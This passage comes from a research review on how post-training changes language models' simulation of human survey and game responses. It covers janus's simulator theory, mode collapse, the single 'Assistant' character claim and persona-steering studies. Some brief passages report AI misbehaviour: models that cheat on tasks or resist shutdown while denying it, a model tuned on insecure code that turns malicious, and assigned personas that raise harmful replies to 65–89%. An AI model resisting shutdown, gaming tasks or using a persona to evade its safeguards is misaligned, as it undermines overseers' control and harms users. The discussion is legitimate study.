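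The overall result for multi-round games doesn't depend on the prompt format. Base models won about 5.0 comparisons for each loss when both models received plain text, and 5.3 when both received the tuned model's chat template, which the base models had never been trained on. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the prompt, including ones that asked for a selfish, emotional or fair-minded player.

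The count of 213 wins to 22 makes the base models' advantage look more uniform than it is. Shapira and colleagues dropped pairs in which either model put an average of less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or in which neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100. Many of the pairs also involve closely related models, so the comparisons aren't independent.

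Win counts also don't measure the size of the advantage. In bargaining, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 among those with 14 billion or more. In the matrix games, the difference was only 0.04 to 0.11. Base models were still far from accurate, since their correlations in bargaining rarely rose above 0.45. Some tuned models had negative correlations. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell from 0.39 before tuning to −0.27 after it, a reversal that overconfidence alone can't cause. The tuned version tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people were more likely to refuse.

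Tuned models did better on the one-shot games and lotteries. They won most of the comparisons in each of the 12 types of game. In the lottery problems, people chose between two gambles, with no opponent.

This seems to conflict with Psych-201, where tuned models did worse in every type of experiment, but the two scores measure different things. A correlation ignores overconfidence, so a model that alternates between 55% and 45% gets the same correlation as one that alternates between 99% and 1% on the same problems. The second model, however, incurs a severe log penalty. A tuned model can therefore be better at predicting which gamble is more popular and worse at predicting the share of people who choose it. Psych-201 also contains the repeated matrix games and the one-shot games that Shapira's team used. If tuning has opposite effects on the two kinds of game, this could help explain why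 the average gap in Psych-201's economic games was so small.

### What people do and what they ought to do

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves a model's predictions toward a normative account of behaviour (how people should act) rather than a descriptive one (how they do act), because raters reward responses they approve of. This improves predictions when people behave roughly as they should, as they may in a single simple decision, but worsens them once people begin to bluff, hold grudges and retaliate.

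Their best evidence comes from the one-shot games. For each game they computed the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

However, "normative" covers two ideas here. The equilibrium describes what a rational, self-interested player would do, while raters are presumed to favour cooperation and fairness. The two conflict in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is to betray the other player. Closeness to the equilibrium therefore shows that tuned models predict textbook rationality, not kindness. Peng and colleagues found signs of both in GPT-4.1's simulated people, who answered factual questions better than the real participants and were also more trusting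 and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare.

The pattern has other possible explanations. One-shot games appear in many textbooks, and post-training may reinforce the textbook answers, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. Base models may also be better at continuing a record of what a particular person has done, whatever that person's motives. This would explain why their advantage appears in the second round, and it fits Psych-201, where most responses follow several earlier ones. General damage from tuning is less plausible, because it should have made the tuned models worse at one-shot games too.

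If the normative account is right, a tuned model should overestimate how many people give the socially approved answer. Suppose 70% of people say they would return extra change to a shop, and the model predicts 98%. It gets the majority answer right but leaves out most of the people who admit they would keep the money. The error would be worse on questions where most people give the disapproved answer, because the model could then get the majority answer wrong as well.

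Two results fit this prediction. The copies in Peng's study tracked real people less well on outcomes where one answer was socially desirable, and they seemed to choose that answer more often. The best tuned models also did poorly on SimBench's questions about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy theories. But GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 out of 100 on the benchmark's test of right-wing authoritarianism, far above its overall average, so a tuned model doesn't fail on every attitude that an assistant would avoid expressing.

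People also overstate their good behaviour in surveys, so a tuned model that leans toward approved answers may match what people say better than what they do. Hu and colleagues found that the best models were more accurate on stated opinions and self-descriptions than on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas, though even those choices were hypothetical. Shapira's team used only games and lotteries, so their explanation remains a prediction for opinions. A direct test would sort survey questions by how strongly raters approve of each answer and compare base and tuned models on them.

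## Where did the claim about one character come from?

A popular explanation for the narrow answers of tuned models is that post-training turns a base model, which can write as almost anyone, into one character. That character is the Assistant, the helpful figure whose turns a tuned model learns to write. Writers developed the idea between 2022 and 2025 in blog essays and on LessWrong, an internet forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI. They knew the models well but ran few controlled tests, and the claim changed as it passed from one writer to another.

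### The simulator and its characters

In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a pseudonymous researcher called janus published *Simulators*, a long post on the forum LessWrong about models trained only on prediction, mainly GPT-3. Writers on AI risk had usually sorted imagined AI systems into agents, which pursue a goal; oracles, which answer questions truthfully; and genies, which carry out commands. janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these. It could write lines for a character with a goal and then for that character's enemy. It answered a question with whatever reply was likely in that kind of document, whether or not the reply was true.

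janus called the model a simulator and the things its text depicts simulacra. To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's parameters stay fixed while the text develops, much as the laws of physics stay fixed while events unfold. A simulacrum may be one person, a whole conversation, or something with no goals at all.

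janus argued that a wrong answer belongs to the simulacrum that a prompt has produced, and that a different prompt may produce one that answers correctly. By analogy, a failed exam reflects the student's knowledge, not a flaw in the laws of physics that govern the student. Likewise, a researcher who mistakes a simulacrum for the simulator will take the opinions given in response to one prompt as the model's own. Argyle and colleagues made a similar point about GPT-3's biases.

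The opposite mistake is to treat the simulator as a character, an actor who enjoys playing roles. janus thought nothing supported this extra hypothesis, and compared it to supposing that physics is an agent who cares about obeying its own laws. On this view, GPT-3 role-played without there being a role-player. The argument was about base models, and one version of the one-character claim is, in effect, that post-training adds such an actor.

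Forum members still disagree about how literally to take the word "simulator". One critic described a document that shows a hash (a short code computed from a text) followed by the text. Computing a hash is easy, but reversing one is practically impossible. The document's author had the text first and computed the hash from it, whereas a model predicting the text would have to reverse the hash, so simulating the author wouldn't help. Defenders replied that janus was describing the text a model produces, not the computation behind it. Opinion research needs only this weaker claim, because survey researchers care whether the answers are distributed like people's, however the model arrives at them.

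*Simulators* barely discusses RLHF and never claims that it leaves a model with a single character. Near the end of the post, janus listed RLHF among several ways to modify a simulator and asked how the model's behaviour would then depart from simulation, but left the question open. janus also described InstructGPT's instruction-following as one of many patterns in human text that a model can reproduce.

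### "Are bugs real?"

janus returned to the open question two months later in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), which compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model. When janus asked "are bugs real?" repeatedly at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely.

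The question "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same reply, so janus first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to be diplomatic about controversial questions. But the model was also repetitive when it wrote a story in the clipped style of the message board 4chan, narrated by a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. It kept having the narrator walk out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI was unlikely to have trained the model on anything similar, so the narrowing of its replies seemed to have spread well beyond the training examples.

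Random numbers gave janus a simpler test. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. With other prompts, the tuned model's favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. (Jang and colleagues found a similar habit in GPT-4o in 2026.)

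A higher temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4, the replies about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they followed the usual template at first but soon broke down into random words. janus also considered removing the most probable tokens and rescaling the rest, but a model is often right to be nearly certain, for example about the second half of a word. Undoing the change would require knowing where the model should be uncertain.

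The replies also tended to return to the same ending after janus edited them. In one test, janus inserted a sentence about people who believe in bugs because they naively take shadows for substance, and let the model continue at a temperature of 0. The model worked in the new idea, then closed with exactly the same sentence, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. janus called such endings attractors and had not found any like them in the base model, even at low temperatures. The model could still reach a different ending, and after one edit it concluded that bugs probably are real.

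Some prompts avoided the collapse. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter printing a random number, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution than davinci. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. Clearly different examples also helped. Questions and instructions, the formats closest to the model's training, were the most likely to trigger the collapse.

A prompt leaves a lot open, and each continuation from a base model can imply different facts about what came before. An interview that doesn't identify the respondent could be with a farmer in one sample and a student in the next. text-davinci-002 had lost variety, often settling on one continuation when many others would have made equal sense. janus wrote that in such cases the model's behaviour resembled that of "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but added that the significance of this was still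 unclear.

For these observations, janus picked the prompts and judged the outputs mostly by eye. The comparison with davinci was also imperfect, because text-davinci-002 was probably built on a different base model, code-davinci-002. However, janus found that code-davinci-002's random numbers were distributed much like davinci's.

### The model had not been through RLHF

The post was originally called *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. Later that November, several people whom janus considered credible reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus shortened the title and added a correction at the top, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post gave RLHF as that model's training. janus had attributed the model's odd behaviour to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

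OpenAI then explained that it had tuned text-davinci-002 with supervised training on demonstrations written by people and on outputs from its own models that raters had given 7 out of 7. Only the next model, text-davinci-003, went through RLHF. So the best-known early evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse came from a model trained without it. This fits the later finding that supervised tuning alone can remove much of the variety in a model's outputs.

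Even with the correction, RLHF may have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired their tendencies from the outputs. Raters' preferences shaped the training either way, because their scores determined which outputs became examples.

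janus also had two examples from models that OpenAI had trained against a reward, in both cases for too long. One summarised every request for advice using the same template, including the same misspellings. The other, which janus knew of only through an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story it was given, it steered toward a wedding party. Once, instead of finding a way there, it inserted a section break and began a new story.

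### A failed replication and Gwern's objection

In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tested text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF, on some of janus's prompts and found that the preference for 97 was gone. On two of janus's random-number prompts and two new ones, the base model code-davinci-002 did not have consistently higher entropy than the two tuned models.

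The reply also reports a test of the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci. The narrator left in six of the first ten continuations, and the text fell into a loop in three, so a base model could reach the same ending. But the temperature was only 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied. The result is therefore better evidence that the narrator leaving was a likely continuation than that base models collapse in the same way.

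The 2023 reply suggested that an RLHF model might keep more variety because of the KL penalty, which ordinary supervised tuning lacks. GX-Chen and colleagues later showed that a weak penalty may preserve little of that variety. The reply's conclusion was more cautious than its title. It acknowledged OpenAI's report that RLHF had made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate and more concentrated, and claimed only that there was no strong argument for blaming RLHF more than other fine-tuning.

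The reply had measured entropy at a single token, the number. Gwern Branwen, a writer known for early experiments with GPT-3, objected that most of the sameness appears only over a longer text. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster may have many equally good moves but lose the game with any of them. Similarly, a model may have many ways to word each sentence but still end every story at a wedding.

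Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely phrasings at each of 20 points in a story. It can write about a million different stories, and the entropy over those stories is 20 bits. If they all end with a wedding, the entropy of the ending is 0. A simulated respondent could likewise explain its answer in a million ways and always choose the same option.

Gwern's own evidence came from poetry. text-davinci-002 would vary its topics and forms, while text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, wrote greeting-card verse and kept rhyming after being told not to. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that the RLHF model was the less varied of the two, the opposite of the random-number result. Gwern suggested comparing the meaning of whole samples using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

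The reply's author answered that the post wasn't meant to show that janus's results were wrong, and agreed that the effect was hard to measure. The author had already tried OpenAI's embeddings but gave up on them because they placed similar completions far apart. Karouzos and colleagues later found that variety of wording and variety of meaning moved in opposite directions in stories, which supported Gwern on the principle.

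### From lost variety to one character

The idea that a tuned model plays a particular character reached a wide audience in January 2023, when Scott Alexander, who had already written about janus's random numbers, published *Janus' Simulators* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Until then, the dispute was about how many different things a tuned model would write. Alexander had assumed that ChatGPT was no longer a simulator and had become something like an oracle or a genie. A remark by nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer on language models, suggested that it was still a simulator and was simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest (HHH) Assistant. Raters penalize the model for playing bad characters, so it plays good ones, and Alexander wrote that now "it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant".

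Alexander's essay reports no experiment on this point and doesn't mention mode collapse. The argument rests on how training works. Rewarding good replies in conversations with an assistant explains how the model behaves in those conversations, but not whether it can still write as Darth Vader, Alexander's own example, when prompted to. Alexander also held that the model would claim to be Darth Vader if raters rewarded that, which suggests that the Assistant is one of many roles it could have learned to favour.

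janus found that a tuned model gave one answer where a base model gave many, and compared the tuned model to a coherent agent. Alexander then gave that agent a name. This is probably how the idea that tuned models give less varied answers merged with the idea that they play a single character. But low variety is weak evidence for a single character, because neither implies the other. A model could play a thousand characters and give each of them one fixed answer, or play a single indecisive character who answers differently every time.

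Later accounts differ on whether the model has only one character. Lambert's course slides on RLHF quote Alexander's sentence but summarise the idea as post-training selecting "one default character", which leaves room for others. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* is closer to Alexander and describes a model that learns to play one character "all of the time". The 2026 forum post *llms roleplay characters* recommends reading janus and nostalgebraist on what Anthropic calls the persona selection model.

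nostalgebraist developed the idea in "the void", an essay of about 17,000 words from June 2025. It is mainly about how little there is to the Assistant. A base model can imitate a journalist or a politician because it has read many of them, but when developers first asked models to write the lines of a helpful AI, no such AI existed for them to have read about. A short description and some training on being helpful, harmless and honest left most of the character blank, and the model had to fill in the rest. People then wrote about how these assistants behaved, later models read what they had written, and the character gradually acquired more detail.

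If this is right, the Assistant may have no settled view on most survey questions. Its answer about farm subsidies, for example, would be the model's prediction of what such a character would think, and developers may not have chosen that answer. The prediction could also vary from one occasion to the next. In the discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist described a user wondering whether the model would, this time, interpret its character as someone who would agree to a request.

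One commenter doubted that a model acquires the character its developers describe. Models sometimes cheat on tasks or resist being shut down, but the Assistant, when asked, denies that it would resist shutdown. And nostalgebraist, whose remark had inspired Alexander's sentence, doesn't treat the Assistant as a model's only mode. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026), nostalgebraist observed that older tuned models can behave in a range of ways that would surprise anyone who knows only their default manner.

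### Three versions of the claim

"One character" can mean at least three things, each with different consequences for someone who asks a tuned model to answer a survey as a retired farmer.

Read literally, Alexander's sentence means that a tuned model can produce only the Assistant. The farmer's answers would then be the Assistant's own, perhaps with some rural vocabulary. Survey results contradict this. Naming a country in the prompt could move the answers of the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues studied far from its defaults, so those answers were not simply the Assistant's.

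A subtler version of the claim is that the tuned model produces other people through the Assistant, as an actor plays a part. The farmer's answers would then be what the Assistant believes a farmer would say. janus saw no reason to assume such an actor behind a base model. This version would explain why the Anthropic model exaggerated when asked for a Russian's view of sex between unmarried adults, much as people exaggerate when they guess what others think. But a model that simulated a Russian directly could make the same error if it were overconfident. Better evidence would be traits of the Assistant that persist in personas that should lack them, such as good factual knowledge in a persona who is supposed to know little.

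The weakest version is that a tuned model defaults to the Assistant but can leave the role. The right prompt would then make the model simulate the farmer directly, rather than simulate the Assistant imitating the farmer. Lambert's slides state this version, and it fits the Python prompt that gave janus a nearly flat distribution of random numbers. It is also the most hopeful version for survey researchers, who could keep a tuned model and change only the prompt. However, avoiding the chat format may not be enough. Most of the tuned Qwen model's extra error remained when Jang and colleagues gave it the base model's prompt. Either the model was still playing the Assistant without the chat format, or much of the extra error is unrelated to which character it plays.

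## Does the evidence show one character behind every persona?

Choosing between these explanations requires a theory of what post-training does to a model's characters. The fullest is in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and nostalgebraist, but state it more formally and survey the evidence.

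### What the persona selection model claims

In this theory, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, the people and characters who might be speaking in a text. When the text is a conversation with an AI assistant, the distribution covers many possible assistants, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example is evidence about which one is speaking, and it gives more weight to characters who would have written that reply and less to those who wouldn't.

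Suppose a base model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being a patient expert, and a patient expert is ten times as likely as anyone else to write each training reply. By Bayes' rule, three replies multiply the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 1,000, which raises the probability to 91%.

The result is still a distribution, and the prompt can shift it further. In the forum version of the essay *The persona selection model*, the three researchers say they are not claiming that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context, or that a model always stays in character. They also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one view, the network merely runs the character, as an operating system runs a program, while on another it has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

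Their main evidence is that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior elsewhere. A model trained to write insecure code began to write about wanting to harm people. Another, trained to use archaic names for birds, wrote that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would have written the training replies. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the past. This also explains why a known remedy works. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same replies no longer suggest malice, and the broader change doesn't appear.

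Models' internal states also offer some support. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that controls this kind of malicious behaviour is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Post-training therefore seems to reuse characters learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find patterns inherited from pre-training easier to interpret, which would bias the evidence towards reuse.

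All this is good evidence that training on a narrow set of replies can change the Assistant's whole character. But we can infer little from it about what a model writes when someone asks it to play another persona, such as a retired farmer.

### From one character to narrow answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues apply the theory to surveys. A tuned model writes the farmer's answer in the Assistant's turn, so they suggest that it may be performing a second-order simulation, in which it simulates the Assistant simulating the farmer. Every answer would then pass through one character and lose variety. A base model continues the interview directly as the participant and may avoid that step. The hypothesis also explains why tuned models are good at stating percentages, since a helpful assistant asked a factual question would report what it knows.

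Even if one character is behind every persona, the answers won't necessarily be narrow, since one novelist can write a hundred different farmers. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that an actor who stays faithful to a part doesn't change how the character behaves. If the Assistant first imagined a particular farmer at random and then answered as that person, the pooled answers could be as varied as those of real farmers.

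Simulated farmers' answers would become less varied if the Assistant treated each request as a question with a best answer and gave the most typical farmer's reply. If 60% of farmers favour a subsidy, every simulated farmer would then favour it. A character trained to give good answers could plausibly do this, but the habit of giving the best answer would have the same effect in a model with no character behind it. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that post-training may simply reduce entropy without changing anything at the level of personas.

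### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant inside three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be treated as a point in space. The team had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. Another language model checked whether the first had adopted the role in each response. The team then averaged the activations over the responses where it had, which gave a point for each role.

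They then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' default responses lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. The team defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between averages:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the roles.

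The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the team gave the base version of Gemma role-play written by the tuned version, the roles differed along nearly the same directions, and Anthropic's summary describes the base and tuned axes as very similar. This shows that a base model distinguishes between characters in much the same way when it reads them, but it doesn't show that the base model would write them in the same way.

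The researchers also steered two base models by adding the axis to their activations while the models generated text. Given openings such as "My job is to", the steered models more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often described a religious purpose. Base models have the axis too, so its existence can't explain why a tuned model's answers are narrower. Post-training could still narrow them by moving the model toward one end of the axis.

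To see how the axis affects role-play, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant's end, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models typically took on these roles while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to invent nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

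So the Assistant can remain detectable when a model plays a role that resembles it, but roles that conflict with it can still greatly change the content of the answers. Lu and colleagues used prompts that assigned personas likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a violent extremist. The models gave harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a persona.

The team scored who seemed to be speaking and whether the reply was harmful, but did not measure how answers to a survey question were distributed. The far end of the axis is also a poor stand-in for the public, because it averages over hundreds of roles that include hermits, ghosts and whales.

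### Does the Assistant stay present in a role?

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the Assistant while a small tuned model, Gemma 3 4B, played other characters. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. The model replied to emotional messages as itself and as four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories about characters with strong emotions.

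The personas kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from every persona. A feature linked to being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of replies, depending on the persona. Most of the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost never active in stories. The researchers conclude that personas, unlike story characters, are built on top of the Assistant. They report that the main findings also hold for Llama 3.1 8B.

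The design makes a shared core easier to find, because the Assistant and the personas were all replying to an emotional user, while the stories had no user to comfort. The validating feature may therefore be active because the model is responding to an emotional user, rather than because one character is behind every persona. That explanation works less well for the feature about being artificial, since an emotional user doesn't explain why that feature would be active when the model plays a dog.

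Danilov and colleagues also found two features that helped switch the model between inhabiting a character and describing one. When they suppressed these features, the text read as if the Assistant were trying to portray the character. One of the features was active in 4% of the Assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher's and nearly all of the other personas'. If this holds for survey personas, the model may inhabit a respondent who resembles the Assistant, such as a teacher, less fully than one who doesn't.

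Personas can share an internal representation of preferences with the Assistant and still hold different views. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that tracks preferences and was found using only the Assistant. Steering along it changed the choices of every persona tested. On open-ended prompts, however, steering could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. The direction may represent what whichever persona is speaking wants.

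Evidence from stories counts against the idea that the Assistant's presence causes the narrowing. If story characters lack the Assistant's features, their stories should stay varied. Yet the Think version of Olmo 3 lost more than 60% of the variety of meaning in its stories, and janus's narrator kept walking out. These models differ from Danilov's, so the conflict is not conclusive, but it suggests that something besides the Assistant narrows what tuned models write.

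### What a plain loss of entropy would predict

The simplest alternative explanation is that tuning only sharpens a model's probabilities, making likely answers more likely without changing their ranking. The table compares this explanation with two versions of the one-character claim.

| Finding | Sharpening alone | Every persona gives the Assistant's views | The Assistant plays each persona |
|---|---|---|---|
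| Coin flips and requested 70/30 splits collapse | Fits | No prediction | Fits only if the Assistant always gives a "best" answer |
| Tuned models' top predictions match people less often | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Differences between groups double | Can fit | Conflicts | Fits |
| Stories lose variety | Fits | No prediction | Hard to explain |

The coin-flip results support sharpening as the explanation, because a coin flip involves no person to imitate and no opinion to express. But tuned models' lower accuracy on Psych-201 suggests that tuning does more than sharpen, since sharpening alone would leave accuracy unchanged. The rest of the change could come from the Assistant's influence, or from a preference for correct or socially approved answers that isn't tied to any character.

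The exaggerated differences between groups are evidence against the idea that every persona gives the Assistant's own views, because that would make the groups more alike. The differences are consistent with an Assistant that performs stereotypes, but sharpening can also produce them. In the earlier example of a new tax, the base model's estimates of support in the two groups were 57% and 43%, and the tuned model's were 70% and 30%. Cubing the base model's probabilities and rescaling them gives the tuned model's figures without any stereotyping.

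Questions that most people in both groups answer the same way would better distinguish the explanations. On these questions, sharpening tends to shrink the difference between the groups, while an Assistant performing stereotypes might still exaggerate it. Grief-Albert and colleagues report averages over all 59 questions, which can't show whether the difference shrinks or grows on these.

The Assistant's preferences do seem to affect one kind of coin flip. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one among those Claude most prefers and the other among those it least prefers. In their example, the model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The lean appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and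 tails, while the base model typically gave each result about 50% of the time.

Sharpening might explain why the tuned model's answers were no longer evenly split, but not why they leaned toward the task that the Assistant prefers. Because the speaker was the user, this lean is the clearest sign that the Assistant's traits can affect what other speakers say. One possible explanation is what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", and another is that the model has learned to expect events to go the way the Assistant would like.

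### Predicting what other people write

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, showed that RLHF models are worse than their base models at predicting arbitrary text. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo with tuned versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with assistants. The tuned models were consistently worse, even on the conversations. The gap generally remained after the team trained both kinds of model a little further on each collection.

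A model that had merely specialized in playing the Assistant should have done relatively well on conversations with assistants. The result counts against that idea but doesn't rule it out, because those conversations also contain users' messages and replies written by people or other models.

The tuned models also ranked the possible words poorly in a test that counted wrong guesses before the right word and ignored the probabilities, so overconfidence was not the only cause of the loss. Their confidence also depended on whose text they were reading. On their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text by people, they gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, which would not happen if tuning had sharpened all predictions in the same way.

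Li and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't involve a character. A long reply is easier to keep coherent if the model can predict where it is going, so a tuned model may learn to build its replies around fixed phrases that serve as an outline. They collected 100 replies from each model to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive words or word fragments) appeared in 60% of the tuned model's replies to a prompt. Their explanation could help account for repetitive interview answers, but it hardly accounts for a fixed choice between A and B, which requires no planning.

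### Views that an assistant would not hold

Models score poorly on SimBench's questions about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs. Hu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to post-training. The poor scores would fit an Assistant character that is reluctant to voice such views.

But the tuned models in SimBench stated percentages instead of voicing opinions, and an assistant can report that many people believe in a conspiracy without endorsing it. The failure may therefore occur because the models underestimate how many people hold such views, or because they tend to avoid even reporting them. The main breakdown by subject covers only the five best models, all tuned, so it can't show whether base models avoid the problem.

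Reluctance to express disapproved beliefs would be easier to detect by comparing a model's estimate of how common a belief is with how often its simulated people express it. Suppose the model estimates that 30% of a group holds a disapproved belief, but only 5% of the group's simulated members express it. Ordinary narrowing of the range of answers could cause some of that drop. If the drop were much smaller for uncontroversial beliefs that the model also estimates at 30%, reluctance would probably explain the difference.

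### How each version of the claim fares

A tuned model can produce characters other than the Assistant. Assigning a different persona in the prompt can take a model from almost never giving harmful replies to usually giving them, which wouldn't happen if it could express only the Assistant's views. The persona selection model is often cited to support the idea that one character is behind every persona, but it doesn't include the claim that a tuned model can produce only the Assistant.

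Some evidence supports the view that the Assistant plays every other persona. Features associated with the Assistant remain active when Gemma adopts other personas, and models sometimes identify as an AI in the middle of a role. However, nobody has shown that these traces narrow the range of opinions a persona expresses, and an Assistant that played its roles accurately wouldn't narrow it at all. For now, the view is a reasonable hypothesis about why some simulated answers are wrong, especially stereotyped or overly agreeable ones.

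The evidence best supports the view that the Assistant is a default that a model can leave. Given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were a fragment of a computer file, much as a base model might. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, coding questions kept models near the Assistant's end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The most recent message had the most influence on a model's position. Survey questions are short, bounded requests, like those that kept the models close to the Assistant, so an assigned persona might weaken over a long questionnaire.

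The tuned Qwen model's errors with the base model's prompt suggest that leaving the default role doesn't necessarily restore the variety of answers. Sharpened probabilities probably account for much of the narrowing on simple choices. Changes in which answer is most likely need another cause, and the Assistant is only one candidate.

### The missing experiment

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee et al., 2026) seems to come closest to a direct test. The paper studies models that simulate users of AI assistants. These simulated users are too cooperative and rarely give up. The team had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and the assistant's side, and took the average difference in activations as a "user" direction.

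Steering along this direction made the simulated people less like an assistant but did not reliably make them more like particular people. The model's requests became shorter and more casual, and a five-point rating of how user-like they were rose from 1.5 to 3.8. Steering also raised the share of conversations that the model predicted a user would abandon from 48% to 67%, but the model predicted the right moment of abandonment in at most 5.9% of conversations. In simulated tutoring sessions, steering exaggerated the behaviours specified in the prompts by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users, and it could override the profiles of individual users.

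Jeong and colleagues studied style and behaviour. An equivalent experiment on opinions would use a family such as Olmo 3, whose developers have released a model from each training stage. Researchers would give each model the same interview transcripts and steer it toward and away from the Assistant by several amounts. They would then measure how much answers vary within each group, how far apart the groups are, and how closely the answers match real survey data. They would also repeat the coin-flip tests, which involve no persona.

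If a tuned model's answers are narrow because the Assistant character shapes them, steering the model away from that character should restore much of the human spread of opinion and bring the answers closer to people's, with little effect on coin flips. Steering a base model toward the Assistant should narrow its opinions. If tuning merely sharpens probabilities, steering along the Assistant axis should do no more than steering by the same amount in a random direction. The random-direction control is needed because almost any disturbance can make answers more varied, as Murthy's team found when they added scrambled text to their prompts. Steering strongly enough to remove the Assistant may also make the simulated respondents answer like mystics.

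## How can researchers get a better simulator?

Researchers can change the prompt, train the model further or correct its answers afterwards. Better prompts need little or no human data, but so far they have brought fairly modest gains. Training and correction have reduced errors more, and both require answers from real people.

### Life stories for base models

In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, a one-line persona changed the base models' answers too little. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, give a base model much more detailed personas. Their method, Anthology, has the model answer "Tell me about yourself" roughly 10,000 times, and each answer is a backstory. One narrator is in their 60s, grew up poor in the backwoods, and remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk. The researchers then put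 each backstory at the start of a prompt, and the model answers a survey as that narrator.

The narrators don't automatically resemble the population a researcher wants to study. The team therefore asks each narrator demographic questions several times and uses the answers to estimate the probability of each trait. It then scores how well a narrator matches a real respondent by multiplying the narrator's probabilities for that respondent's traits. A narrator with a probability of 0.8 for the respondent's age group, 0.5 for their education level and 0.9 for their party would score 0.36. In the version that usually worked best, each respondent gets the highest-scoring narrator, and several respondents can share one.

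Moon and colleagues tested Anthology on three Pew surveys, using six to eight questions from each. With Llama 3 70B, its Wasserstein distance was 3% to 10% lower than that of the better of two prompts that only listed demographic traits (0.227 versus 0.238, 0.313 versus 0.348, and 0.288 versus 0.296). Two random halves of the human sample were much closer to each other, at 0.057 to 0.091. With Mixtral 8x22B, another base model, a plain demographic biography did better than this version of Anthology on two of the three surveys.

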